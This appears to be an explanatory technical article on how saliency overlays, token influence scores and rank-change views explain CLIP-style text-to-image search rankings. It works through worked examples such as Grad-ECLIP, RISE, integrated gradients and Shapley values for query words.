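# Explaining text-image search rankings with saliency maps, token influence scores and rank-change views

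## What does it mean to explain an image ranking?

Text-to-image search takes a written query and ranks the images in a collection by how well they fit it. Since 2021, it has usually relied on a joint embedding model, a neural network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) in one shared space, where a program can compare them directly. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Such a model can search images that have no tags or captions, but it returns only an order and a score for each image, so when a search goes wrong there is no matched keyword to inspect.

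Researchers and tool builders have offered three kinds of display to explain rankings. A saliency overlay is a heatmap on top of an image that shows which regions contributed to its score. A token influence score measures how much each word of the query raised or lowered the score. A rank-change view shows how many places chosen images rise or fall when someone edits the query. Overlays and token scores are both attributions, meaning that they divide a model's output into contributions from parts of its input. An attribution usually explains only the score of one image for one query, but a ranking depends on how the scores of several images differ.

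### From pictures and words to an ordered list

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns an image into a vector, a second turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the image and text interact only when a program compares their vectors. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, point out that this separation lets a search engine operator compute and store every image's vector in advance. At search time, only the query needs encoding, and approximate nearest-neighbour algorithms find the closest image vectors without checking the whole collection.

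The two sides are comparable because of how the model learns. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, N² numbers in all. N of these belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches, say a photo of a dog with the caption of a bridge. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatches lower. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which sets 32,768 matches against more than a billion mismatches at every step. This is contrastive training. For image i, the quantity to make small is

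loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where s(i,j) is the similarity of image i with caption j, and τ is a small positive number that sharpens the contrast. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images.

Adding the same amount to every score in the batch would not change the loss, because the amount would cancel in the fraction. CLIP's training therefore directly constrains how scores compare, but not their absolute level. *EmbeddingGemma 2*, a recent Google model (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), adds separate penalties to calibrate absolute scores for tasks that use a fixed threshold to decide what counts as a match.

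Both encoders split their input into pieces. Most image encoders now follow the Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch the way a language model treats a word. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each patch becomes a vector, receives a marker of its position, and passes through a stack of layers in which the patches exchange information. The Vision Transformer also puts one extra position in front of the patches. This position corresponds to no part of the picture, and its final vector represents the whole image.

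CLIP's text encoder similarly splits the query into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes the final vector at a marker placed after the last token. This end marker and the extra position on the image side are the summary tokens.

The summary token makes explanation harder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Grad-ECLIP*, a method for explaining CLIP's scores, that the final vectors of the patches play no part in the score. A patch affects the score only by passing information to the summary token in earlier layers. Explanation methods therefore have to reconstruct a heatmap rather than read it off the output, and they differ in how they do it.

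With one vector v for the image and one vector t for the query, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The score s is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search engine computes s for the stored images, sorts them by score from high to low, and shows the top results.

To measure how good such lists are, researchers take queries for which they already know a correct image and count how often it turns up near the top. In the notation of *HADA* (2023), a method for merging several retrieval models, recall at k is

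R@k = (1/N_q) Σ_q 1(q, k)

where N_q is the number of queries and 1(q, k) equals 1 if a correct image for query q is among the first k results, and 0 otherwise. The usual values of k are 1, 5 and 10. A common test set is a part of the MS COCO photo collection with 5,000 images and, by the count in *ELIP* (2025), 25,010 captions that serve as queries. The size of the collection matters, since a smaller one holds fewer wrong images to confuse with the right one. *Your Negative May not be True Negative* (2023) accordingly reports results both on the full 5,000 images and on subsets of 1,000.

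Most queries in these test sets have only one or a few images marked as correct, and *ECCV Caption* (2022) objects that recall at k gives a model no credit for returning a suitable image that isn't marked. Recall at k also doesn't explain failures, so a developer can learn that 40 queries in 100 failed without learning why.

### Joint embedding models in 2026

CLIP now has many successors. On 30 November 2026, the French company Mistral released an open model nicknamed Clipstral and compared it with 14 other open encoders. These included SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and PE-Core, which all follow CLIP in pairing an image encoder with a text encoder. Only the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which is not derived from CLIP, beat Clipstral in Mistral's image retrieval tests.

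It belongs to a family of models made by retraining a large multimodal model, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, to produce vectors. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's version. EmbeddingGemma 2 and Gemini Embedding 2 also belong to this family. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced the latter for Google in March, in *Gemini Embedding 2*. The technical report of the same name (2026) gives its recall at 1 on MS COCO as 62.9%.

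These models process images and text in one shared network. A search still encodes the query and each image separately and then compares them by cosine, so for ranking they remain dual encoders. Li and colleagues keep a summary token at the end of the input, while Schechter Vera and colleagues average the final vectors of all tokens, so every token position in their model contributes directly to the score. Both models also receive words that the user never typed. Qwen3-VL-Embedding gets an instruction, by default to represent the user's input, and EmbeddingGemma 2 gets a prefix that names the task. The designer of a token influence chart has to decide whether to show those words.

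Alibaba also provides a reranker, a second model that takes the query and one candidate image together and estimates whether they match. When a reranker sets the final order, an explanation of the cosine score covers only the first stage of the search.

The choice of explanation method also depends on access to the model. According to *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026), Google, Amazon and ByteDance offer their leading multimodal embedding models only through paid or proprietary interfaces, while Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA release the weights. Many overlays and token scores need gradients, which measure how an image's score responds to tiny changes inside the network, and an interface that returns only vectors does not supply them. Editing the query and checking how the ranks change works with both kinds of access.

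### Three mugs and three displays

Take the query "red mug on a wooden table" and a collection of three images. The scores are invented for illustration:

- Image A, a red mug on a wooden table: 0.31
- Image B, a red mug on a steel counter: 0.30
- Image C, a blue mug on a wooden table: 0.28

The ranking is A, B, C, which is what most people would want. If the test set marks A as the correct image, the query counts as a success for recall at 1. If the model had scored B at 0.32, a change of only 0.02, the query would have failed at k = 1 and succeeded at k = 2.

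A saliency overlay for A would highlight the mug and perhaps, more faintly, the grain of the table. The overlay for B would also highlight the mug but leave the counter mostly dark. A token influence chart for A would show a bar for each word, say a long one for "mug", shorter ones for "red", "wooden" and "table", and almost nothing for "on" and "a". The chart for B would differ because a word's influence depends on the image it is paired with.

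A rank-change view needs at least one edited query. With two edits it might look like this, where a positive number means places gained:

| Edited query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red mug on a steel counter | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| blue mug on a wooden table | −1 | −1 | +2 |

These rank changes are invented, like the scores, but they illustrate that each row of the table describes all three images, while an overlay or a token chart describes only one.

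Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) at the University of Amsterdam built InfoCIR, a working system for developers and researchers that shows the displays side by side. Its searches are slightly more complex than the mug query because the user supplies both a reference image and a text describing what should be different, for instance a photo of a forest with the words "in autumn colors". A component called SEARLE converts the reference image into an artificial word and puts it into a sentence with the user's text. CLIP's text encoder turns that sentence into a single query vector, and the system ranks the collection by cosine similarity as before.

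InfoCIR's explanation panel contains a saliency map, a bar chart of token attributions and a grid called a Rank-Δ heatmap. The grid compares the original search with searches for rewritten queries that a language model proposes. Green cells mark images that moved up, and red cells mark images that dropped.

The panel's three views explain different things, though they are easy to mistake for views of the same thing. The saliency map covers the reference image or an image from the results. The bar chart covers the match between the query and a target image that the user has picked as ideal. The grid follows all the images that the original search returned. A user who moves from the bar chart to the grid therefore moves from one image's score to the order of many images, and the layout doesn't mark this change.

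### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks why a search engine put A first may want to know any of three things.

One question is why image A scored 0.31 for a given query. Overlays and token charts address this question, which concerns a single image-query pair. Even explaining one score involves an implicit comparison. Moeller and colleagues, for example, measure contributions against an "empty" baseline pair made of a black image and a row of meaningless padding tokens.

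Another question is why A ranks above B. The answer depends on the score difference, here 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01, whose sign determines the order. None of the three displays shows this difference directly. A user can place the overlays of A and B side by side and try to subtract one from the other by eye, but both highlight a red mug, and the 0.01 difference may come from a more faintly highlighted region.

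The last question is which edit would change the order. A rank-change view answers this counterfactual question only for the edits that somebody thought to try. The answer can be correct and still leave the other two questions open. For example, replacing "red" with "blue" lifts C to the top, but that does not explain why A originally ranked above B.

Dravilas and colleagues describe a usage scenario that mixes the questions. A user uploads a green apple with the text "a red apple" and gets a mixture of red and green apples and other fruit. The token chart shows that "red" contributed weakly to the score of one match. The user then accepts the suggestion "crimson apple", and the chosen target moves from rank 12 to rank 2, which shows that this edit works. The scenario doesn't explain why eleven images ranked above the target under the first wording. Perhaps "red" contributed weakly to their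 scores too, and they scored higher for another reason. The scenario also says the weight on "red" grows after the edit, although "crimson apple" no longer contains the word, so it is safer to read it as a sketch of intended use than as the record of a session. Dravilas and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions give only local insight into specific query-image pairs.

### Faithful and plausible

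An explanation can address the right question and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. They are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's process for reaching its output.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, trained on justifications written by people. The text will sound right because the component learned to produce text that does, but nothing ties it to how the system reached the decision. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two qualities, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

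The mug images show how the confusion arises. A glow over the red mug in A looks correct to anyone who has read the query, but it would look just as correct if the model had drawn most of the score from the table or from the soft lighting common in photos of crockery. A bright patch in a seemingly empty corner could faithfully show that the model relies on a watermark there, even though it looks like a fault in the method. In both cases, the viewer judges the overlay by what a person would look for in the picture, which is not evidence of what the network computed.

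Faithfulness is harder to check than to define, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to compare an explanation with. According to a thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers usually test faithfulness in language models through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. For image search, one such proxy is to delete the regions that an overlay marks as important and record how far the similarity score falls. This tests the overlay as an explanation of one image's score, and an overlay could pass without explaining the 0.01 difference that puts A ahead of B.

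## How is a saliency overlay computed?

To make a saliency overlay, a program computes one number for each pixel or patch of the image and then turns those numbers into colours. Tools colour the numbers in much the same way but compute them very differently. Depending on the tool, a red spot on a mug can mean that the score is sensitive to the pixels there, that attention flowed from them to the summary token, that they resemble the query, or that the score falls when they are hidden.

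### Pixel gradients

The simplest number is a slope. CLIP's similarity score changes smoothly with the brightness of each pixel, so a program can calculate how fast it changes. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026), in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, still draw their overlays this way in a study of image search with long captions. For the pixel at column x and row y, they compute

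S(x,y) = max over c of |∂s/∂I_c(x,y)|

where s is the similarity score and I_c is the pixel's red, green or blue value. If the three slopes are 0.001, −0.004 and 0.002, the pixel gets 0.004.

A high number means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score. It doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall, because taking the absolute value removes the sign. It also doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to the score. If a mug is already so red that more red makes no difference to the score, the slope is close to zero, no matter how much the match depended on the colour.

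Maps of raw slopes tend to look speckled. Ghazanfari and colleagues smooth theirs with a Gaussian blur (σ = 11), which spreads one bright pixel into a spot about 26 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. They then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, colour it from blue to red, and blend it half and half with the picture. On four images, the overlays for five models all covered broad areas. They take this as a sign that the models use many regions at once, though the blur would broaden any map.

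### Grad-CAM and gScoreCAM

Another family works with the network's own features instead of pixels. Late in an image encoder, each position in a coarse grid has a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Taking the same entry from every position gives a channel, a small grey picture of where some learned feature is present. Class activation maps, or CAMs, add up these pictures:

M_i = Σ_c w_c A_c,i

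A_c,i is the value of channel c at position i, and w_c is that channel's weight. Methods in this family differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

Grad-CAM also uses gradients. The weight w_c is the gradient of the score with respect to channel c, averaged over all positions. A patch is therefore bright when it is rich in features that, on average across the image, raise the score.

In CLIP's Vision Transformers, the patches' final vectors don't affect the score, so their gradients in the last layer are exactly zero and a Grad-CAM map of that layer would be blank. Zhao and colleagues therefore go back one layer, to the last point where the patches can still affect the score, and so does *gScoreCAM*, by Chen, Li and colleagues.

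gScoreCAM builds on an older method called ScoreCAM, which replaces the slope with a measurement. ScoreCAM enlarges each channel to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims the picture wherever the channel is weak, and runs CLIP on the dimmed picture. The resulting score, after a softmax that makes all the weights positive and sum to 1, becomes the channel's weight. One of CLIP's convolutional image encoders has 3,072 channels in its last layer, so a single overlay takes 3,072 runs.

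Chen and colleagues cut this to 300 by ranking the channels by average gradient and discarding the low-ranked ones, which makes the method 8 to 10 times faster. They also discarded channels because most respond to something other than the object. When they compared single channels with the objects' outlines, the best channel had an overlap of 0.76 (shared area divided by combined area), while a random one had 0.145.

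The map depends strongly on how the cosines are scaled before the softmax. Suppose two dimmed pictures score 0.20 and 0.30. If the raw cosines go into the softmax, the second channel gets only 1.1 times the weight of the first, so the map is nearly a plain average of the channels. Multiplying the cosines by 100 first, as CLIP does when it turns scores into class probabilities, gives the second channel about 22,000 times the weight of the first, so the map shows almost nothing but that channel.

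### Following attention through the layers

Patches exchange information through attention. For every position, a transformer layer computes a query vector q (no relation to the search query), a key vector k and a value vector u. To update position i, the layer compares q_i with the keys of all positions and mixes their values accordingly:

a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j

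Here d is the length of the vectors, and the weights a_ij are positive and sum to 1. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

A map of the summary token's attention weights can't, on its own, explain why an image matches one query rather than another. CLIP's image encoder doesn't take the search query as input, so the map is identical for "red mug" and "wooden table".

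Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the query in through the gradient. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∂s/∂A × A)

Then they track how influence accumulates. A table R records how much each position has drawn from every other. Before the first layer, each position contains only itself, so R starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every layer updates it by

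R ← R + Ā R

and the summary token's row of the final R becomes the heatmap.

The product Ā R includes what a patch contributes indirectly, through other patches. In an example with two layers and two patches, the summary token's weight on patch 1 in layer 1 is 0.1, and patch 2's weight on patch 1 is 0.3. In layer 2, the summary token's weight on patch 2 is 0.2. The final score for patch 2 is 0.2. The final score for patch 1 is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16, of which 0.1 is direct and 0.06 comes through patch 2.

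In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) wrote out these rules for CLIP's similarity score, with one table for the image and another for the text. The colour of a patch shows the attention that could have carried information from it to the summary token, counting only links that would raise the score if strengthened. The rules ignore the feed-forward blocks between the attention steps. The method has several names. Zhao and colleagues call it GAME, Chen and colleagues call it HilaCAM, and others call it GAE.

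### Comparing patches with the query

A more direct method, which needs no gradients, treats each patch as a miniature image. The program computes the cosine between the patch's final vector and the query vector, then colours the patch by the result. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still computes maps like this, with class names as the texts, to label every pixel of an image.

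Labelling pixels is different from explaining a score, though. Replacing all the final patch vectors with random numbers would turn the overlay to noise but leave CLIP's ranking unchanged. In *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, Xiao (2025) discusses attractive overlays that an engineer at his company, Jina AI, made from the similarity between words and patches in its jina-clip-v2 model. Xiao calls them a heuristic because training matches whole images with whole texts, never patches with words. In his view, any local match is a by-product of objects and words appearing together in the training data.

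MaskCLIP, which Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, designed for outlining objects, gets closer to the score. Some versions of CLIP end in an attention step followed by a linear layer F, and for those the image vector is

F(Σ_i a_i u_i) = Σ_i a_i F(u_i)

The whole-image vector is then a weighted average of one vector F(u_i) per position, with weights a_i. In MaskCLIP, Zhou and colleagues compare each F(u_i) directly with the text, and adapt the same idea to the Vision Transformer. These vectors do feed into the score, but MaskCLIP discards the weights along with the queries and keys that produce them. As a result, the brightest spot on the map can be a patch that closely resembles the search query but received almost no attention.

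Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that plain similarity maps often highlight the background instead of the object. Their method, CLIP Surgery, rebuilds the later attention layers so that each patch draws on patches with similar value vectors. It replaces softmax(QKᵀ) with softmax(VVᵀ), where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions. The rebuilt layers run in a parallel path that skips the feed-forward blocks.

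CLIP Surgery's second change deals with stray spots. The map for an empty string looked much like the noise in maps for real labels. CLIP Surgery therefore estimates what the patches have in common with texts in general, by averaging over a set of labels, and subtracts it. The colour then shows how much more a patch resembles one label than the others. As a result, the map for "mug" can change when someone adds "cup" to the list, even though CLIP's score for "mug" stays the same.

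### Grad-ECLIP, step by step

Zhao and colleagues combine the value vectors with the gradient. Their derivation starts at the end of the image encoder. In the last layer, the summary token's vector is the sum of two parts: the attention output o, which it has just gathered from the patches, and the vector x that it carried over from earlier layers. If everything after the attention step were linear, the image vector would split the same way:

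P(o + x) ≈ P(o) + P(x)

P stands for that remaining processing, which is only approximately linear because CLIP's layers contain feed-forward blocks. The vector x splits again into the contributions of the earlier layers, and the similarity score becomes roughly a sum of one partial score per layer. For images, Zhao and colleagues draw only the last layer's partial score.

From the attention formula, the summary token's output is a weighted sum of value vectors:

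o = Σ_i a_i u_i

The next step is to express the score through o. Zhao and colleagues approximate it by a weighted sum of the entries of o, with one weight w_c for each channel c, and choose the weights so that the approximation has the same slope as the real score:

s ≈ Σ_c w_c o_c, with w_c = ∂s/∂o_c

Putting the first formula into the second and changing the order of the sums gives each patch a term of its own:

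s ≈ Σ_i a_i (Σ_c w_c u_i,c)

The terms need not add up to the actual score, because matching the score's slope does not guarantee matching the score itself. Each term can still be interpreted at this point as the attention that the patch received times the value of what it supplied.

Zhao and colleagues then depart from the derivation. CLIP's softmax weights are extremely sparse, with nearly all the attention on a few patches, and a map that keeps them looks just like a map of raw attention. So they replace a_i with a "loosened" weight, which takes the similarities between the summary token's query vector and the patches' key vectors and stretches them evenly from 0 to 1:

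λ_i = (q · k_i − min) / (max − min)

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, add that the procedure divides q and each k_i by their lengths before the stretching. Dividing q has no effect on λ, but dividing the keys does, because keys differ in length.

The last step sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

H_i = max(0, λ_i Σ_c w_c u_i,c)

Cui and Fan prove that the inner sum Σ_c w_c u_i,c in H_i equals ∂s/∂a_i, the slope of the score with respect to the attention on patch i. A patch is bright if a little more attention to it would raise the score, with this effect scaled by how well the patch matches the summary token's query vector compared with the rest of the image. H_i is close to the patch's contribution to the score but not equal to it, because it leaves out the attention the patch actually received. Zhao and colleagues also merge the layer's heads into one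 before they compute anything, and Cui and Fan object that this changes the model.

This example again uses the query "red mug on a wooden table", with the mug on wood in image A and on steel in image B. Each image has only a mug patch, a surface patch and a blank wall that contributes nothing and only sets the bottom of the scale. The vectors have two channels, and the gradient weights are w = (0.04, −0.02) in both images. The value vectors are (3, 1) for the mug, (2, 3) for the wood and (1, 4) for the steel. The mug's inner sum is 0.04 × 3 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.10, and the other sums are calculated the same way.

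| Patch | q · k / √d | Softmax a | Loosened λ | Inner sum | λ × inner sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug (A and B) | 9 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wooden table (A) | 5 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steel counter (B) | 5 | 0.018 | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Blank wall (A and B) | 1 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the softmax weights, the wooden table and the steel counter would barely register, at 0.0004 and −0.0007. Loosening the weights magnifies both nearly thirty times relative to the mug, so the table shows up as weak evidence for A. The counter counts against B twice as strongly as the table counts for A, but the overlay doesn't show it because the ReLU sets negative scores to zero.

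### Hiding parts of the image

Masking methods skip the derivations. They hide part of the picture and look at the new score.

*RISE* (2018) does this at random. For each mask, a program switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies it with the picture so that the hidden parts turn black. After N masks, pixel i gets

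S_i = (1 / (N · E[M_i])) Σ_n s(x ⊙ M_n) M_n,i

where x is the image, M_n is the n-th mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and E[M_i] is the average visibility of the pixel. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid, a typical setting.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one framework, shows that this number is essentially the average score when the pixel stays visible. This average differs from the pixel's contribution to the score. If half-hidden versions of image A score 0.20 on average, every pixel starts from about 0.20, and a mug pixel might reach 0.22. The differences across the overlay are therefore small, and with too few masks, much of them can easily come from random variation between masks.

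Images with black rectangles also look unlike ordinary photographs. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, point out that explanations made by covering parts of an image depend on whether the covered area is filled with black, noise or blur. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, blocks attention instead of changing pixels. It uses K-means, a standard clustering procedure, to group similar patch vectors, so the mug's patches might form one group and the wall's another. Then it reruns the encoder once per group, setting the attention scores for that group's patches to minus infinity in every layer and head. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no information can leave those patches.

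The result for group k is the drop in score, Δs_k = s − s_k, where s_k is the score with the group blocked. This drop is probably the closest of the quantities in use to what viewers assume a heatmap shows. Agarwal and colleagues divide each drop by the sum of all drops and assign that share to every patch in the group. Suppose image A scores 0.31, and its score falls to 0.22 with the mug blocked, 0.28 with the table blocked and 0.30 with the wall blocked. The drops are 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01, so the map shows 69%, 23% and 8%.

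Blocking a group sometimes raises the score, which makes its drop negative and can distort the shares. For example, drops of 0.05, 0.01 and −0.04 sum to only 0.02, so the shares are 250%, 50% and −200%. The shares also don't account for group size, so a hundred wall patches that together lower the score by 0.03 get the same colour as three mug-handle patches that together lower it by the same amount.

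### How long an overlay takes

Zhao and colleagues timed most of these methods on one RTX 3090 graphics card, from feeding in the image and text to finishing the map.

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0114 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.0117 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.0165 |
| GAME (attention propagation) | 0.0228 |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.9423 |
| RISE | 6.2376 |

For a results page with 20 images, Grad-ECLIP would take a third of a second and RISE about two minutes. The gradient methods in the table are fast because the backward calculation can stop at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels.

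A search engine could narrow this gap by encoding the masked copies in advance, as it does the originals. It could then produce a RISE map for any later query with a few thousand vector comparisons, but it would have to store 4,000 vectors per image instead of one. Concept Cluster Importance would need only one vector per group, and its published illustration uses seven groups. RISE also needs only vectors from the model, so it works with closed interfaces that don't provide gradients, although the user would have to pay for 4,000 requests per image.

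### From numbers to colours

The drawing takes three operations, and each of them removes information that matters for a ranking.

Clipping sets negative numbers to zero. In the mug example, this gives the steel counter in B the same colour as the blank wall, although the counter was evidence against the match and the wall was neutral. Before clipping, the surfaces in the two images differ by 0.03 (0.01 against −0.02). Afterwards they differ by 0.01. This loss matters because evidence against a match is often what separates the second result from the first. With Grad-ECLIP, a tool could keep this evidence by leaving out the final ReLU and drawing negative patches in another colour. This would not work for attention propagation, which clips inside every layer.

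Interpolation enlarges a coarse grid of patch values to cover the image. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, but an encoder with 16-pixel patches provides only 196 values, and one with 32-pixel patches provides 49, or one for every 1,024 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills in the rest by blending neighbouring values, so a pixel halfway between a patch at 1.0 and a patch at 0.1 gets 0.55. The smooth glow that seems to follow the rim of a mug comes from this blending, and the model computed nothing at that level of detail. The map is less precise than even the patch grid suggests, because by the last layer each patch's vector also carries information from other patches.

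Rescaling comes last. It maps the lowest number in the image to 0 and the highest to 1:

h′ = (h − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling turns image A's values of 0.10, 0.01 and 0 into 1, 0.1 and 0. The map would look the same if all three original values were ten times smaller. Every image therefore has a spot of the hottest colour, whether it ranks first with a score of 0.31 or nine-hundredth with 0.12. Even an empty query produces a map with the full range of colours. If a method doesn't clip, the coldest colour only marks the patch with the lowest value in that image, which may still have raised the score.

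Using one colour scale for all the results on the page would help with methods that measure in units of the score, such as Concept Cluster Importance, which uses raw score drops. It would help less with Grad-ECLIP, because the loosened weight λ has already rescaled each image to its own range.

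## How is a word's influence computed?

A token influence chart for "red mug on a wooden table" needs only six numbers, one per word, while an overlay needs at least 49. The text encoder is a transformer, like most image encoders, so the gradient and attention methods used for overlays also work on words. Words are also easier to remove than patches, because a text with one word missing still looks fairly ordinary and a dual encoder only has to rerun the text side to score it.

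### Gradients and attention

Before its first layer, the text encoder looks up each token in a table and gets a vector x_i. Gradient times input multiplies this vector by the slope of the similarity score with respect to it:

g_i = x_i · ∂s/∂x_i

The result estimates how far the score would fall if x_i shrank to zero at a constant slope. A negative result means the word lowers the score. The slope is rarely constant, though, and as with pixels, it is close to zero where the score has levelled off.

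Attention relevance uses the same update rule as the attention overlays. Paiss and colleagues take the word scores from the end-of-text token's row in the text encoder's table. As with the overlays, clipping prevents negative scores.

Grad-ECLIP also works on text. To compute a word's influence, Zhao and colleagues add up the results from the last eight layers instead of using only the last one, because eight did best in their word-deletion test. They again keep only the positive part.

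*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIP4DM, a method that uses negative values to look for caption words that don't fit the image. It keeps these values by leaving out the attention rule's clipping. It also averages the last three layers instead of multiplying the tables of successive layers, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, which would make the signs hard to interpret. A negative bar in CLIP4DM means roughly that more attention to the word would lower the score.

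### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, which stands for an empty text, and ends at the query x. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, use it to score the words of captions. For entry i of the input, the formula is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

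where α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the query. In practice, a program averages the slope at a few dozen values of α. It then adds up the results for all the entries of a token's vector to get one number per token.

Suppose the baseline scores 0.15 and the one-word query "mug" scores 0.27. If the score rises by 0.12 in the first half of the path and then levels off, gradient times input gives zero, because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path, where the score is flat. Integrated gradients gives 0.12. With several words, the integrated gradients bars always add up to s(x) − s(x′), apart from small numerical errors. Neither gradient times input nor attention relevance guarantees this.

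With the padding-token baseline of Moeller and colleagues, each bar shows a word's share of the gain over a meaningless text. Unlike the two endpoints, the intermediate points don't correspond to any text. At α = 0.5, for example, every position holds a blend of a word and padding.

### Deleting one word at a time

Deletion is the easiest method to explain to a user. The influence of word i is the drop in score when it goes missing:

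d_i = s(query) − s(query without word i)

For the mug query, deletion takes seven text encodings, one for the full query and six for the shortened ones. The image vectors don't change, so the same seven encodings give the bars for every image in the collection. Deletion also works with closed interfaces.

A program can remove a word in several ways. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) block attention to the word's tokens, but not to the start, end and padding tokens. The alternatives they list are cutting the word out or replacing it with an "unknown" or "mask" token. Cutting "red" out of the mug query moves the words after it one position forward, while blocking attention leaves them where they were.

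Redundant words are a serious problem for deletion. Take the query "kitty cat", a photo of a cat, and these invented scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.15 |
| kitty | 0.27 |
| cat | 0.27 |
| kitty cat | 0.28 |

Deleting "kitty" lowers the score from 0.28 to 0.27, and so does deleting "cat". Together the two words raise the score by 0.13, but each gets a bar of only 0.01 because the other word alone provides most of that increase.

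Deletion instead overcounts the influence of words that work only as a pair. Suppose a photo of a sausage in a bun scores 0.15 with an empty text, 0.16 with "hot", 0.17 with "dog" and 0.29 with "hot dog". Deletion then gives "hot" an influence of 0.12 and "dog" 0.13. These add up to 0.25, although the two words together raised the score by only 0.14.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Two measures from game theory treat the words as players in a team and test each word in more than one context. If v(S) is the score of a text that keeps only the words in the set S, then adding word i changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Both measures take a weighted average of this change over all the sets S that don't contain i, but they use different weights.

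With n words in the query, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of words in S. The weights look complicated, but they amount to adding the words one by one in every possible order and averaging what word i contributes. "Kitty cat" has two orders. If "kitty" comes first it adds 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12, and if it comes second it adds 0.28 − 0.27 = 0.01. The average is 0.065. "Cat" gets 0.065 as well, and the two bars add up to the full gain of 0.13.

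The weighted Banzhaf value imagines instead that a coin decides separately for each of the other words whether it stays, with probability p:

β_i = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

At p = 0.5 every set has the same weight, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. This equals the Shapley value for two words, but the two can differ for three or more. Suppose someone types "cat kitten kitty", and any one, two or three of these words score 0.27, while the empty set scores 0.15. A word then adds 0.12 if it comes first and nothing otherwise. It comes first in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 0.04. Only one of the four possible sets of the other two words is empty, so its Banzhaf value is 0.03.

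| Query | Word | Deletion | Shapley | Banzhaf (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitty cat | each | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| hot dog | hot | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| hot dog | dog | 0.13 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| cat kitten kitty | each | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

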